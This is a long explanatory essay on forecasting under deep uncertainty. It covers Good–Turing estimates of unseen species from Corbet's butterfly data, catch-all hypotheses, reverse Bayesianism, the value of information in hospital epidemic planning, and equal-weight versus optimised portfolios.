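Tetlock and colleagues admit that they found long-range accuracy by "posing easy questions in a placid period of history". They propose that sceptics and optimists choose questions for each other and commit in advance to how much each result would change their minds.

They give an example of such a bet, on how far specialists will outperform well-educated non-specialists on forecasts of more than five years. The sceptics might expect an effect size of zero, with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the optimists 0.20, with a standard deviation of 0.15. If both expectations follow normal distributions, the nuclear specialists' advantage of 0.40 in the old data is about 800 times as likely on the optimists' view. The border specialists did worse than the non-specialists by 0.08, a result about six times as likely on the sceptics' view. Neither side is bound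 by these results, because nobody had placed the bets and only one side had chosen the questions.

A bet about specialists also doesn't quite test Keynes and Davidson, because they could be wrong about the future even if specialists know no more about it than other people. Steady calibration over ten or twenty years, on questions that sceptics had picked, would be strong evidence against them. Calibration that kept breaking down from one period to the next would support their view. The world would look like the one Davidson described if, for example, events given a 20% chance happened a fifth of the time in one decade and half the time in the next, and past frequencies and trends failed just as badly as predictors.

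The next large group of questions from the 2022 tournament can be scored in 2030. Even perfect scores would not test whether people can foresee events that nobody thought to ask about.

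## Whether anything can be said about possibilities nobody has thought of

A forecasting tournament can't include a question that nobody has thought to ask. Several other methods are meant to provide useful information about such gaps without filling them. People use "unknown unknown" for at least three different failures, and how well these methods work depends on which one is involved.

A collector listing the butterflies of a valley in 1700 may leave out a species that lives there, which is a missing outcome. The collector may also be certain that two butterflies on the list are the male and female of one species when they belong to different species, which is a false belief. The collector can't wonder which butterflies carry a particular gene, because nobody yet has the concept of a gene.

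In *How can we know unknown unknowns?*, the psychologist Michael Smithson separates "false convictions" from things people aren't aware of at all, because the two need different remedies. People can test their convictions by checking other sources or trying to explain the matter to a novice. Smithson also points out that people can't list what they haven't imagined, and can't identify their own current false convictions either, since it makes no sense to say "I believe this and it is false".

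People can estimate how many errors they have made without knowing which ones they are. About three in ten of the early forecasts that people in the Good Judgment Project made with certainty were wrong, so a reader could expect a similar share of errors in a new batch of such forecasts. A similar method can work well for outcomes nobody has thought of.

### The next butterfly

Alexander Corbet, a British naturalist, trapped butterflies in Malaya for two years in the early 1940s. He caught 9,031 butterflies of 620 species, according to *corbet*, the page on his data in the documentation for the statistical software R. He caught 118 of the species only once. How likely was his next butterfly to belong to a species he had never caught?

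Alan Turing and his statistical assistant I. J. Good worked out a way to answer questions like this while breaking codes in the Second World War. Chatterjee, Diaconis and Holmes (2025), in *Estimating the size of a set using cascading exclusion*, derive it by leaving out one observation at a time. Set one butterfly aside and ask whether it would have been new to someone who had caught all the others. It would have been if it is the only specimen of its species, and not otherwise. If Corbet repeats this for all n butterflies, the answer is yes once for each of the n₁ species he caught exactly once. This gives the Good–Turing estimate:

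chance that the next observation is a new kind ≈ n₁/n

The algebra confirms it. If species i makes up a share pᵢ of the butterflies that fly into the trap, the expected number of species caught exactly once in n catches is the sum over all species of n·pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹. Dividing by n leaves the sum of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹, which is the chance that the last butterfly belongs to a species not among the first n − 1. When the sample is large, the chance that the next butterfly belongs to a new species is almost the same.

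For Corbet's data, the estimate is 118/9,031, or about 1.3%. Chatterjee and colleagues cite a proof by Herbert Robbins that the typical error is no more than about 1/√n, however common or rare the species are. Here that is 1.05 percentage points, nearly as large as the estimate, but the bound has to cover the worst case. Estimating the typical error from the numbers of species that Corbet caught once (118) and twice (74) gives √(118 + 2 × 74)/9,031, or about 0.2 points.

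Corbet didn't need to name or imagine any missing species to make this estimate. The philosopher and statistician Zabell (1991) explains in *Predicting the Unpredictable* that people can't have prior beliefs about a particular species whose existence they don't suspect, but they can have opinions about abundances, such as how common the most common species is, or the second most common.

### Two more years in Malaya

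Corbet asked the statistician R. A. Fisher how many new species he would find if he went back for another two years. Good and his colleague George Toulmin later improved on Fisher's answer. Orlitsky, Suresh and Wu (2015), in *Estimating the number of unseen species*, give their calculation, which uses the number of species caught once, twice, three times and so on up to fifteen:

118 − 74 + 44 − 24 + … + 6 = 75

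Corbet caught 255 species in this range an odd number of times and 180 an even number of times, and the estimate is the difference, 75.

The alternating signs look like a conjuring trick, but they have a simple origin. Suppose a collector catches a species λ times on average in two years, with catches arriving at random. The chance of missing it in the first two years and catching it in the next two is

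e^(−λ)(1 − e^(−λ)) = e^(−λ)(λ − λ²/2 + λ³/6 − …)

Each term on the right, ignoring its sign, is the chance of catching the species exactly once, twice, three times and so on. Adding up over all species therefore gives the expected number caught once, minus the expected number caught twice, plus the expected number caught three times, and so on. Corbet had counted how many species he actually caught each number of times. If the catches arrive at random, the typical error is about the square root of the number of species found in all four years, or √(620 + 75) ≈ 26.

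The method becomes unreliable if Corbet plans to stay much longer. For a return trip t times as long as the first, the formula multiplies the number of species caught i times by tⁱ. With t = 2, or four more years, it predicts 8,388 new species from the same fifteen numbers. Leaving out the last number, the six species caught fifteen times, changes the prediction to minus 188,220. Orlitsky and colleagues reduce these swings by cutting the sum off at a random point and averaging over the possible cut-offs, so that errors in opposite directions largely cancel. They prove that the longest return trip for which anyone can make reliable predictions, relative to the first, grows only with the logarithm of the sample size, so predicting twice as far ahead requires roughly the square of the original sample size.

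Going further requires an assumption about how quickly species become rarer down the list. Eriksson (2026), in *The Unseen Species Problem Revisited*, assumes that abundances follow a power law and predicts

620 × ((1 + t)^α − 1)

new species, where α is the share of species caught only once, here 118/620 ≈ 0.19. This gives 87 new species for two more years and about 360 for twenty. The second figure depends heavily on the power law, which Corbet's data can't confirm for species too rare to have appeared.

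Eriksson also distinguishes predicting what people will discover from estimating what exists. A software company may be able to predict how many new bugs its users will report next month, though it has little idea how many bugs the program contains. Some bugs may be so rare that no user will ever encounter them.

### Why wars and inventions are harder

The Good–Turing estimate assumes that every observation comes from the same unchanging mix and that one observation doesn't affect another. The observer must also be able to tell whether two observations are of the same kind.

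The assumption of independence does not fully hold for real butterflies, because members of a species gather in the same places. Eriksson shows that predictions can still work if whole days of collecting are independent of one another and each day can bring in only a limited number of species. Without some such limit, predictions can fail completely. For example, if all the animals in a region live in a single cave, an explorer will discover either all of them or none, and nothing found outside the cave will show how many are inside.

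Inventions can resemble the cave. The transistor made possible many devices that nobody could have built before, so those devices were not separate draws from a fixed mix. Also, once someone has invented the telephone, later telephones don't count as inventions. Almost every invention is therefore the only one of its kind, and by the formula the next one is certain to be new, which is true but useless.

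The estimate for wars depends on how a historian classifies them. Suppose there have been ten. If the historian thinks each had unique causes and counts it as its own kind, n₁/n is 10/10, and the estimated probability that the next war will be of a new kind is 1. If the historian sorts them into six civil wars and four wars between states, n₁/n is zero. Knight complained that people making business estimates had no valid basis for classifying instances, and the historian has the same problem. Biologists also disagree about how to classify species, but less. Wars also violate the assumption of an unchanging mix, because a new weapon or alliance changes which wars are likely afterwards.

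People most want to know how much damage a Black Swan will do, and even a reliable estimate of its probability would leave that out. Corbet could put the chance of a new species at 1.3% without learning anything about what the species would be like.

### The catch-all hypothesis

When there is nothing to count, a person can still reserve some probability for "something not on this list". Philosophers call this entry the catch-all hypothesis. Suppose a doctor thinks there is a 60% chance that a patient has disease A and a 30% chance that the patient has disease B, and leaves 10% for diseases she hasn't thought of. A blood test then gives a result that occurs in 2% of patients with A and 1% of patients with B.

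Under Bayes' rule, she multiplies each credence by the probability of this result if that hypothesis is true, then scales the answers so that they add up to one. For the catch-all, she needs the probability of the result in a patient with some disease she can't name. Her conclusion depends on that probability, and she has no obvious way to find it.

| Assumed chance of the result under the catch-all | Disease A | Disease B | Catch-all |
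|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 79% | 20% | 1% |
| 2% | 71% | 18% | 12% |
| 50% | 18% | 5% | 77% |

Disease A is four times as probable as B in every row, so the doctor can rank the diseases on her list, but she can't tell whether to believe that the patient has either of them. A result that is rare with every disease on the list should make her suspect that the list is incomplete, though she can't calculate how strong that suspicion should be.

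Wenmackers and Romeijn (2015), in *New theory about old evidence*, accept this gap and describe the catch-all with a set of probability assignments instead of a single one. When someone proposes a new theory, they split the catch-all into that theory and a smaller catch-all, and keep the ratios between the older theories' probabilities the same. Ordinary Bayesian reasoners with the true hypothesis on their list will eventually make nearly the same predictions as that hypothesis. *On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism* (2021) proves that Wenmackers and Romeijn's method doesn't guarantee this, because people could endlessly propose false hypotheses tailored to fit the existing data. The paper restores a version of the guarantee by giving new hypotheses no credit for data that came in before anyone proposed them. That seems too strict for some cases in science. Physicists had known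 about an oddity in Mercury's orbit for decades when Einstein explained it, and they rightly counted this in favour of his theory.

*A Bayesian Model of Credence in Low Energy Supersymmetry* (2024) uses narrower catch-all hypotheses. Supersymmetry is a proposed theory in particle physics that gives each known type of particle a partner. It is compatible with another proposal, grand unification. For each piece of evidence that either or both could explain, the model adds the hypothesis that some other viable theory can explain it. It is easier to say how probable the evidence would be if this hypothesis were true, since the hypothesis is defined as explaining the evidence. But the physicist now has to judge how likely it is that such a theory exists, and that is hardly easier.

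Another approach is to start with a list so long that it needs no catch-all. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) includes every hypothesis that a computer program can express. A hypothesis whose shortest program is K bits long gets a prior weight of 2^(−K), so an extra ten bits reduce the weight by a factor of about a thousand. A "new" theory was then already on the list, with a weight set before the evidence came in. The solution works only in theory, because no program can find the shortest program for every hypothesis, and nobody could work through the whole list anyway.

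### Soares on the average surprise

Soares, who argued against the maxmin rule, relies on the same ideal. In a computable universe, a reasoner who considered every computable hypothesis would never overlook a likely one. He concludes that Black Swans reveal a limitation of human reasoners and do not require a special kind of uncertainty. People should expect to have missed things and allow for that in their ordinary credences.

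His example is whether there will be a cure for Alzheimer's disease in seventy years. Nobody can list all the surprises that might affect the answer, but one can ask how the average surprise would affect it. Someone who thinks that most surprises would make a cure easier should raise their credence, and someone who thinks the opposite should lower it. His advice amounts to

credence = (1 − q)c + qa

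where q is the chance of a major surprise, c is the credence in a cure without one, and a is the credence in a cure given an average surprise. If c is 50%, q is 40% and a is 70%, the answer is 58%.

If there is no reason to expect surprises to push the credence in either direction, Soares would leave it at 50% but expect it to change a great deal over the years. As with the bent coin, this affects behaviour, because waiting, learning more, or looking for missed hypotheses becomes more valuable.

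This is sensible advice for Alzheimer's disease, because the history of medicine provides some evidence about a. Unexpected discoveries have produced treatments more often than they have eliminated them. For many other questions, nobody has comparable evidence. If a could be anything from 10% to 90%, the credence in the example could range from 34% to 66%, and a defender of credence ranges would report that range. Soares would choose a single number within it because people have to act, but he doesn't show that the choice depends much on the evidence.

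Soares can name some of his Black Swans. He observes that whole-brain emulation (running a copy of a person's brain on a computer) would surprise the average person but is already among his own hypotheses. This shows that a well-read person can have a longer list of hypotheses than other people. Soares accepts that he has blind spots too, and for those he can rely only on the average.

### Ngo on the wrong question

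Sometimes a person can't ask the right question. Richard Ngo, in *Communicating effectively under Knightian norms*, imagines someone two hundred years ago asking whether physics will be the fastest-moving science in 2023. Even after considering every science they knew of or could imagine, they would almost certainly miss computer science. Other questions turn out to be ambiguous or confused. If all humans have become digital in a thousand years, for instance, it isn't clear whether humans are extinct. The question of how much phlogiston weighs has no correct answer, because phlogiston, a substance chemists once thought burning things released, doesn't exist.

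Ngo thinks that in fields where such failures are common, people should allow for them when they state their beliefs. He suggests giving one percentage for "true", another for "false" and a third for gaps in one's own concepts. Someone who can't imagine humans and aliens ever cooperating might still report a credence of 10% to 30% that they will. Ngo would base the third percentage on the kind of support a theory has, such as how long its author has thought about the subject and how many successful predictions the author has made. One can't use the theory's content to set this percentage, because the theory may have the wrong concepts.

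On the question about physics, the person should lean towards "no", because any science they have failed to imagine might overtake physics. For most questions, unimagined possibilities don't clearly favour one answer. Ngo admits that people usually add the third percentage to whichever side doesn't have the burden of proof, which he calls "a pretty unprincipled approach".

He was writing about arguments over whether advanced AI might destroy humanity, in which he thinks people often talk past each other because only some of them make this adjustment. One commenter replied that doubting a model is comforting only if the beliefs one falls back on are comforting. This is right, and it also applies to Soares's formula, since a large q moves the answer towards a, whatever a is. Another commenter thought that people could do better by naming the parts of their model that might fail and describing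 what failure would look like. That helps with doubts about known parts, but it helps less with the worry, raised in a reply to that comment, that a central concept will turn out not to be meaningful.

### Why standard state spaces leave no room for unawareness

Economists have tried to describe mathematically a person who has never thought of something. In 1998 Eddie Dekel, Barton Lipman and Aldo Rustichini proved that the usual tools can't do it. In the standard model, there is a single state space, an event is a set of states, and a person knows some events and not others. They proposed three conditions for being unaware of an event:

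- Someone who is unaware of an event doesn't know that it has happened, and doesn't know that they don't know.
- Nobody ever knows that they are unaware of a particular event.
- Someone who is unaware of an event is also unaware of being unaware of it.

If the couple who leased the restaurant are unaware of a possible closure order, then by the last condition they are also unaware of their unawareness. By the first condition, they therefore don't know that they don't know they are unaware of the order. But by the second condition, they could never know that they are unaware of it, so "they don't know they are unaware of the order" is true in every possible state. The standard model normally assumes that people know everything that is true in every state, so it can't represent a couple who don't know this.

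One can drop this assumption and require only that people who know something also know whatever follows from it, but the result is hardly better. Anything true in every state follows from every event, so if the couple knew anything, they would also know everything that is true in every state. They don't, so they know nothing, including the rent.

The theorem shows that leaving out a possibility is different from including it and having no information about it. It doesn't show that people are aware of everything. Later models, including some that Burkhard Schipper helped to develop, use several state spaces, with less detailed ones for people who are aware of less.

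### Reverse Bayesianism

When people notice a possibility they had missed, they need to revise their probabilities. In ordinary Bayesian learning, evidence rules out some possibilities, and the probabilities of the others rise in proportion. The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule for the reverse case, in which a person becomes aware of a new possibility. Schipper (2024), in *Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility*, describes the rule as keeping the relative probabilities of the old possibilities the same.

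Take the man who knew that his urn held three red balls for every black one, and then discovers that somebody has added something green. His old probabilities were 3/4 and 1/4. If he now gives green 20%, he has 80% left, and reverse Bayesianism tells him to divide it in the old ratio:

red = 0.8 × 3/4 = 0.60, black = 0.8 × 1/4 = 0.20

The rule doesn't tell him why green should get 20% and not 2%.

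Other rules can supply that number when someone samples repeatedly. In 1838 the English mathematician Augustus De Morgan suggested always adding one imaginary observation of something new to the count. Zabell shows that a version of this rule follows from a natural way of representing ignorance about which kinds exist and how common they are. Suppose someone who knows nothing about the contents of an urn draws three red balls and one black ball, putting each back. The rule gives the next ball a probability of 3/5 of being red, 1/5 of being black and 1/5 of being a new colour. If it turns out to be green, the probabilities become 3/6 for red and 1/6 each for black, green and another new colour. Red remains three times as probable as black, as reverse Bayesianism requires.

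De Morgan's rule would have served Corbet badly. After 9,031 butterflies it gives a chance of 1 in 9,032 that the next will be a new species, less than a hundredth of the Good–Turing estimate, because it ignores how many of the earlier catches were new. Schipper discusses a more flexible rule, under which the chance of something new after n observations of k kinds is

(αk + θ)/(n + θ)

θ reflects how much novelty the person expected at the start, and α reflects how much past novelty makes them expect more. De Morgan's rule has α = 0 and θ = 1. With α = 0.19 and θ = 0, the formula gives about 1.3% for Corbet. The result depends heavily on α and θ, and for something like the history of technology nobody has a sample that would settle which values to use.

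### Steele and Stefánsson's objection

The philosophers Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson object that a new possibility can change the relative probabilities of the old ones. In one of their examples, a man's partner has told him she is working late, but he sees her going into his best friend's house. He concludes that the two are having an affair. Then someone suggests a possibility he hadn't thought of, that they might be planning a surprise party for him. This should make an affair seem less likely than before, relative to an ordinary friendship.

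Some invented numbers make this clearer. Suppose that before that evening he gave an affair a probability of 5% and friendship 95%. He thinks a secret visit has a 50% chance if there is an affair, but only a 0.5% chance if they are just friends. After seeing the visit, his credence in an affair is

(0.05 × 0.5)/(0.05 × 0.5 + 0.95 × 0.005) ≈ 0.84

Once he thinks of the party, he raises the chance of a secret visit between friends to 5%. The same calculation then gives a probability of 0.34 for an affair. The odds have moved from about five to one in favour to about two to one against, though he has seen nothing new.

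A defender of reverse Bayesianism can reply that the man is comparing the wrong things. His old list contained an affair and a visit between friends for no special reason, and these are still in a ratio of about five to one. The party is a separate entry, though it is also a kind of friendship. This saves the rule, but he can apply it only after deciding which of his old possibilities have kept their meaning, and he may not be able to tell in advance. The green ball raises a similar doubt. If someone has tampered with the urn, they may also have taken out some red balls, so the old ratio of three to one may no longer hold.

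### DiGiovanni's argument from unawareness

Possibilities nobody has thought of matter more for people who want to do the most good for everyone, now and in the distant future. Anthony DiGiovanni argues that such people are unaware of so many consequences of their actions that they often have no basis for preferring one action to another. Mogensen had reached a similar conclusion about charities because there is little evidence about their indirect effects. DiGiovanni adds that nobody has thought of some of the effects, and that people have thought of others only in very vague terms.

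Suppose one charity would save ten more lives than another, counting only the effects people can foresee. If unforeseen effects could shift the comparison by a thousand lives in either direction, the first charity could save anywhere from 990 fewer lives to 1,010 more. Soares would treat the average unforeseen effect as zero if there was no reason to expect it to favour either charity, so the ten lives would decide the matter. DiGiovanni objects that assuming the unforeseen effects cancel out is a definite judgement about them, which also needs evidence. He thinks a person asked whether the first charity is more likely, less likely or equally likely to do better can reasonably answer "none of the above".

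This disagreement is much the same as the earlier one about the untested coin. People disagree about whether having no reason to favour either side is itself a reason to treat them equally. They can resolve the question for a coin by tossing it, but they can't run the equivalent test for a donation, because nobody will ever add up all its effects.

One could use history to estimate how good or bad the surprising effects of well-meant actions are on average. But the record contains only the effects that people have noticed and traced to their causes, and the past may be a poor guide to the far future.

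Another reply is that people can reduce their unawareness. Instead of choosing between two charities, a donor could pay for research into what both are missing, or for systems that detect surprises early, such as networks of laboratories that share data on unusual pathogens. On this view, people should suspend judgement only as a last resort. This is good practical advice, and it has an excellent record in medicine. But it doesn't fully answer DiGiovanni, because research also has unforeseen effects, and someone who counts every consequence has to include them.

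The argument is much weaker for someone with a narrower aim. A donor who wants to prevent malaria in one district over the next five years can count cases afterwards and learn which programmes had surprising results. The donor may be no better at imagining possibilities in advance than someone trying to improve the whole future, but surprises that affect malaria in the district will show up in the case counts.

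Corbet also succeeded because he asked only how much he was missing. He could estimate that because he could learn something about the next catch from each one, even though he could not name one missing butterfly, just as nobody in 1900 could have named most of the inventions of the next century. When a problem has no such repetition, people can sometimes reword it to cover causes they haven't imagined, as the couple could have done by planning for three months without customers. But none of these methods gives the doctor the probability of her test result under a disease she has never thought of. And a collector in 1700 could have caught every butterfly in the valley without learning that his list left out their genes.

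## Whether sorting problems by tractability works better in practice

If Corbet had simply labelled the gaps in his collection "unknown unknowns", he might never have asked how large they were. So perhaps people should set the labels aside and ask what they could do to answer each question. But this advice also has to help people who are planning a hospital or investing money, and it might not, even if the categories describe problems rather than the world.

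### Six questions to ask about a problem

Someone who sorts problems by tractability might ask:

- Can anyone list the outcomes that matter? If not, it is safer to plan for broad consequences than for particular causes, as the restaurant couple could have done.
- Is the process stable, and is there enough data on it? If so, ordinary statistics will usually do.
- Can the data separate the rival models? In the fish market they couldn't, and the economist needed a different kind of data.
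- Is the computation affordable? If not, a rough rule may have to replace the full calculation.
- Do rare extremes dominate the result? If they do, an average of past cases can be badly wrong.
- Is more analysis worth its cost? If not, it is time to decide.

Several of these questions are decades old, and the people who first asked them were mostly not writing about Knight.

A problem does not always get harder as it gets bigger. Warren Weaver, a mathematician at the Rockefeller Foundation, used billiards to explain this in *Science and Complexity* (1948). Nineteenth-century physicists could predict the path of one ball and, with much more effort, of two or three. Ten or fifteen took too much labour, although the theory still applied. With millions of balls on a huge table, the problem becomes easier again, as it did with the litre of air, because physicists can use statistics to work out,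 for example, how many balls hit a stretch of rail each second. Weaver called problems of this kind disorganised complexity. The method works only if the balls move haphazardly. If someone lines them up and sends them off in parallel, they never hit one another, and the usual averages are wrong.

Life insurers use the same method without needing a theory of why a particular healthy man dies in an accident. Weaver's remaining group, organised complexity, contains problems with many variables that depend on one another in an orderly way, such as what determines the price of wheat. He thought neither the old physics nor statistics could solve these, and hoped that electronic computers and mixed teams of specialists would. His groups are a good start, but they put a whole subject in one class, even when some questions about it are easier than others. The price of wheat is hard to explain, but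 it is usually easy to predict that tomorrow's price will be close to today's.

The economist and artificial intelligence researcher Herbert Simon came closer to classifying individual questions in *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems* (1973). He listed six marks of a well-structured problem, including a mechanical test for any proposed solution, a way to represent every situation and move the solver might consider, and accurate predictions of what each move would do in the real world. The computing and searching required must also be practicable. What is practicable depends on the solver's computing power and patience, so Simon thought structure was a matter of degree and depended on the methods available.

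One of his examples is designing a house. An architect who wants an original design can't list in advance all the possible materials, which might include ice or camel hides, let alone all the possible designs. The problem is much better structured if the architect uses a standard plan, even for the same client and plot.

Simon thought that problems become well structured as people prepare them for solving. In *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning*, also from 1973, the planning theorists Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber were less hopeful about public policy, and called problems such as street crime "wicked". People who blame crime on a shortage of police and people who blame it on poverty have already chosen different remedies, and no test will show that either side has finally solved the problem. A city also cannot build a motorway as an experiment and then undo its effects.

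The six questions are useful only once people roughly agree on what would count as a good result. They do not cover disputes about what the city should aim for, which more data or faster computers would not settle.

### When rare extremes dominate

Taleb (2009), in *Errors, robustness, and the fourth quadrant*, sorts decisions by how extreme events can get and by how much their size matters to the person deciding. A process has thin tails if extreme values hardly affect the total, and fat tails if a few of them can account for much of it. A payoff is simple if it depends only on whether something happens, and complex if it also depends on how large the event is. Forecasting & Futurism (2009), an actuaries' newsletter, gives a census headcount as an example of a simple payoff, because it depends only on whether each person is alive. The table adds some invented examples.

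| | Thin tails | Fat tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Simple payoff** | Counting the living for a census | A bet on whether the next flood will cost more than $10 million |
| **Complex payoff** | The total weight of a ferry's passengers | An insurer's total bill for floods |

Only the fourth quadrant counts as dangerous. Suppose that every flood costs at least $1 million, and that the chance of one costing more than x million is x^(−α). One analyst estimates α at 1.1 and another at 1.2. A record of 100 floods would not show which is right, because an estimate from that many floods is typically off by about 0.11.

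| | α = 1.1 | α = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a flood costs more than $10 million | 7.9% | 6.3% |
| Average cost of a flood | $11 million | $6 million |
| Share of the expected total that comes from the worst flood in a thousand | 53% | 32% |
| Average cost to an insurer who pays at most $10 million per flood | $3.1 million | $2.8 million |

This disagreement is tolerable for someone betting on a $10 million flood, but not for an insurer who covers every loss in full. More data helps only slowly, since a record of 500 floods has about a 60% chance of including none from the worst 0.1% of floods. The insurer can do better by limiting the payout, which brings the two estimates close together without more research, though flood victims still bear the rest of the loss.

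However, simple payoffs are not always safe. Whether anyone will use a nuclear weapon in war next year is a yes-or-no question, but the odds are still very uncertain even though no one has done so since 1945. It can also be hard to tell whether a process is fat-tailed, because a short record of its losses may contain no extreme ones.

### What more analysis is worth

The last of the six questions has a standard formula. The value of information is

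E_r[max over a of E[u(a) | r]] − max over a of E[u(a)]

where a is an available act, u is utility and r is a possible result of the research. The first term is what a person expects to get by seeing the result before choosing, and the second is what they expect to get by choosing now. If no result would change the choice, the two terms are equal. The research is then worth nothing to this decision, however much uncertainty it would remove.

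*Map:Territory::Uncertainty::Randomness*, a post by Davidmanheim on the discussion forum LessWrong (22 January 2016), argues that a problem's tractability matters more than whether its uncertainty is aleatory or epistemic. Suppose that knowing which side a die will land on is worth $100 in some game, but building and testing a model to predict it would take at least 10 hours of work worth at least $25 an hour. The model would cost at least $250, so the modeller may as well treat the die as random, even though they could probably predict the throw with enough physics.

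The post does not describe the game, but a $120 prize for naming the right face would fit. A guess would win $20 on average, so perfect prediction would add $100. If the person could play ten times using the same model, perfect prediction would add $1,000, and the model might be worth building. Whether to treat the die as random therefore depends on how many times the person can play.

Perfect information is also worth at least as much as any partial information about the same thing. If a perfect prediction would not be worth the resources it takes, a rough model that takes as many won't be either, so a quick calculation is often enough to rule the model out. Davidmanheim applies the same reasoning to earthquakes. Predicting the exact time of one might require taking the Earth apart to measure it, which would not be worthwhile, but monitoring systems that give a short warning are worthwhile.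 A commenter on the post describes a continuum from what people already know, through what they could easily find out, to what only an advanced civilisation could find out. The commenter thinks a decision does not depend on how much of the remaining uncertainty is quantum chance and how much is a failure to gather facts.

People can use the value of information to decide when to stop looking, but they still have to model what they haven't found out, such as a defect that two backup pumps from the same batch might share.

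Machine-learning researchers have made a related proposal. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* suggests starting from decisions instead of the two usual labels.

### A hospital in the first month of an epidemic

Lo and Mueller turned their five levels of uncertainty into a checklist for businesses. It has a column for each level and a row for each part of the business, and managers fill in the issues that belong in each cell.

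A single item can have entries in every column. A new trading fund usually knows how much cash it has on the first day (level 1). Ordinary deposits and withdrawals add modest randomness (levels 2 and 3), and very good or bad results can cause large flows that nobody can fully quantify (level 4). Some contracts also let other firms reuse the fund's collateral in unspecified ways with unspecified third parties (level 5). Much of the work of sorting uncertainty into these columns is splitting the business into separate questions.

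Their example for a trading strategy lists "flu pandemic" under level 5. This is reasonable for a trader, who may have no idea how a pandemic would affect share prices but can limit positions and losses. A hospital manager deciding how many beds to prepare for the same pandemic faces different questions.

Suppose a hospital has 40 patients in the first month of a new epidemic, and the number has been doubling every six to eight days. Someone who calls the whole situation Knightian uncertainty may conclude that forecasting is useless. Someone who calls it risk may extend the trend for eight weeks and forecast between 5,120 and about 25,800 patients. A manager who sorts by tractability would treat the growth rate, the public's response and later variants of the virus as separate problems.

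The growth rate is tractable over short periods. Two weeks ahead, the same doubling times imply between 135 and 202 patients. If people usually enter hospital about ten days after infection, most of these patients have already caught the disease, so a change in behaviour now would have little effect on the forecast.

The public's response is much harder to predict. This population has never faced this disease, and the forecast itself may frighten people into staying at home. But the manager can plan without predicting it. Suppose the hospital has room for 200 of these patients, and an emergency ward takes ten days to open. At the fastest doubling time, the number of patients would multiply during those ten days by

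2^(10/6) ≈ 3.17

Work on the ward should therefore begin when the hospital has about 63 patients (200/3.17), which could happen within four days. The manager has to count patients and assume a maximum growth rate, but doesn't have to guess how many people will stay at home next month.

Nobody can list the properties of variants that do not exist yet. A laboratory could estimate how often its samples will contain a new variant, much as Corbet could with butterflies, but not how ill it would make people. The manager can instead ask what the hospital would do if twice as many patients arrived, or if they stayed twice as long, for whatever reason. Agreements with neighbouring hospitals would help in either case. Lo and Mueller suggest that, as a first approximation, people can usually ignore uncertainty on a much longer timescale than their decision. On that advice, the two-week plan need not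 account for later variants.

Sometimes a manager can't wait for a trigger. Suppose the builders need an answer tomorrow, and there is a 40% chance that the outbreak will be large. Opening the ward costs $2 million. If it stays closed and the outbreak is large, transfers and cancelled operations cost $6 million. The expected cost of leaving it closed is 0.4 × 6 = $2.4 million, so opening it is cheaper. If a survey could reveal overnight how large the outbreak will be, the manager would open the ward only if it was needed, at an expected cost of 0.4 × 2 = $0.8 million. That is $1.2 million less than the cost of opening it without the survey, so the survey is worth up to $1.2 million. If the results would take a month, the survey is worth nothing for this decision.

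The 40% is a weak estimate so early in an epidemic, but the manager doesn't need a precise one. A perfect survey is worth at least $0.8 million for any chance between 20% and 60%, so the manager could justify paying $100,000 for one anywhere in that range. This partly answers the objection that calculating the value of information requires already having probabilities. It doesn't help with possibilities that the calculation leaves out.

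The comparison with a single label is a little unfair, because few careful analysts would give an epidemic just one. Walker and colleagues' matrix allows separate entries, and an analyst using Spiegelhalter and Riesch's list would also distinguish doubts about the growth rate from doubts about what the model leaves out. Much of the benefit comes from splitting up the question. The six questions mainly add practical matters, such as how long the ward takes to open and when the survey results would arrive, which have little to do with how uncertain anyone is.

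### Equal shares and optimised portfolios

Researchers in finance have tested how well sophisticated methods work when data are limited. In 1952 the economist Harry Markowitz worked out how an investor should divide money among assets, given their average returns, how much each return varies and how closely the returns move together. Investors have to estimate all of these, which means 350 numbers for 25 assets and 1,325 for 50. A much simpler rule, called 1/N, is to put an equal share into each of the N assets.

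In *Optimal versus naive diversification* (2009), DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal compared 14 optimising models with the equal-shares rule on seven datasets. They estimated the models from past returns and scored them on later ones, using three measures: the Sharpe ratio, which divides the average return above that of a safe investment by the standard deviation; the safe return an investor would accept in place of the portfolio; and the amount of trading required. No model was consistently better than equal shares.

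They also used figures for the US stock market to calculate how much data Markowitz's method would need to beat equal shares. It would need around 3,000 months (250 years) with 25 assets and about 6,000 months (500 years) with 50. Investors typically use five or ten years of data.

DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (2006), in *1/N*, an earlier draft, show how a small error can ruin the calculation. Two assets both have an average return of 8% and a standard deviation of 20%, and their correlation is 0.99. The best portfolio has half the money in each. But if the investor estimates the first asset's return at 9%, Markowitz's method gives them weights in proportion to

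0.09 − 0.99 × 0.08 = 0.0108 and 0.08 − 0.99 × 0.09 = −0.0091

These add up to 0.0017. Dividing each by that total gives 635% of the investor's money in the first asset and −535% in the second, which means selling the second short. Such errors are common. If returns are normally distributed and independent from year to year, two such assets would appear to differ by at least one percentage point in about a quarter of ten-year samples.

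The amount of data needed depends on how good equal shares already are. Yuan and Zhou (2024), in *Why Naive 1/N Diversification Is Not So Naive*, derive an approximate condition for large portfolios. If S is the best possible monthly Sharpe ratio and equal shares achieve a fraction δ of it, the basic optimised portfolio needs T months of data such that

N/T < (1 − δ²)/(1 + δ²/S²)

With S = 0.144, roughly that of the S&P 500, and δ = 0.85, 25 assets require about 3,200 months, close to the earlier study's figure. If equal shares achieved half of the best possible ratio, the formula would require about 433 months, or 36 years. Yuan and Zhou also found that investors could beat equal shares by combining them with an optimised portfolio, provided the number of assets was small compared with the number of months.

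Gelmini and Uberti (2024), in *The Equally Weighted Portfolio Still Remains a Challenging Benchmark*, repeated the comparison with data up to 2023. Again, no method won on every dataset and measure, but more methods won in some cases than in the original study. The basic optimised portfolio had a Sharpe ratio of 0.42 on one dataset, compared with 0.19 for equal shares, but only 0.06 on another, compared with 0.22 for equal shares.

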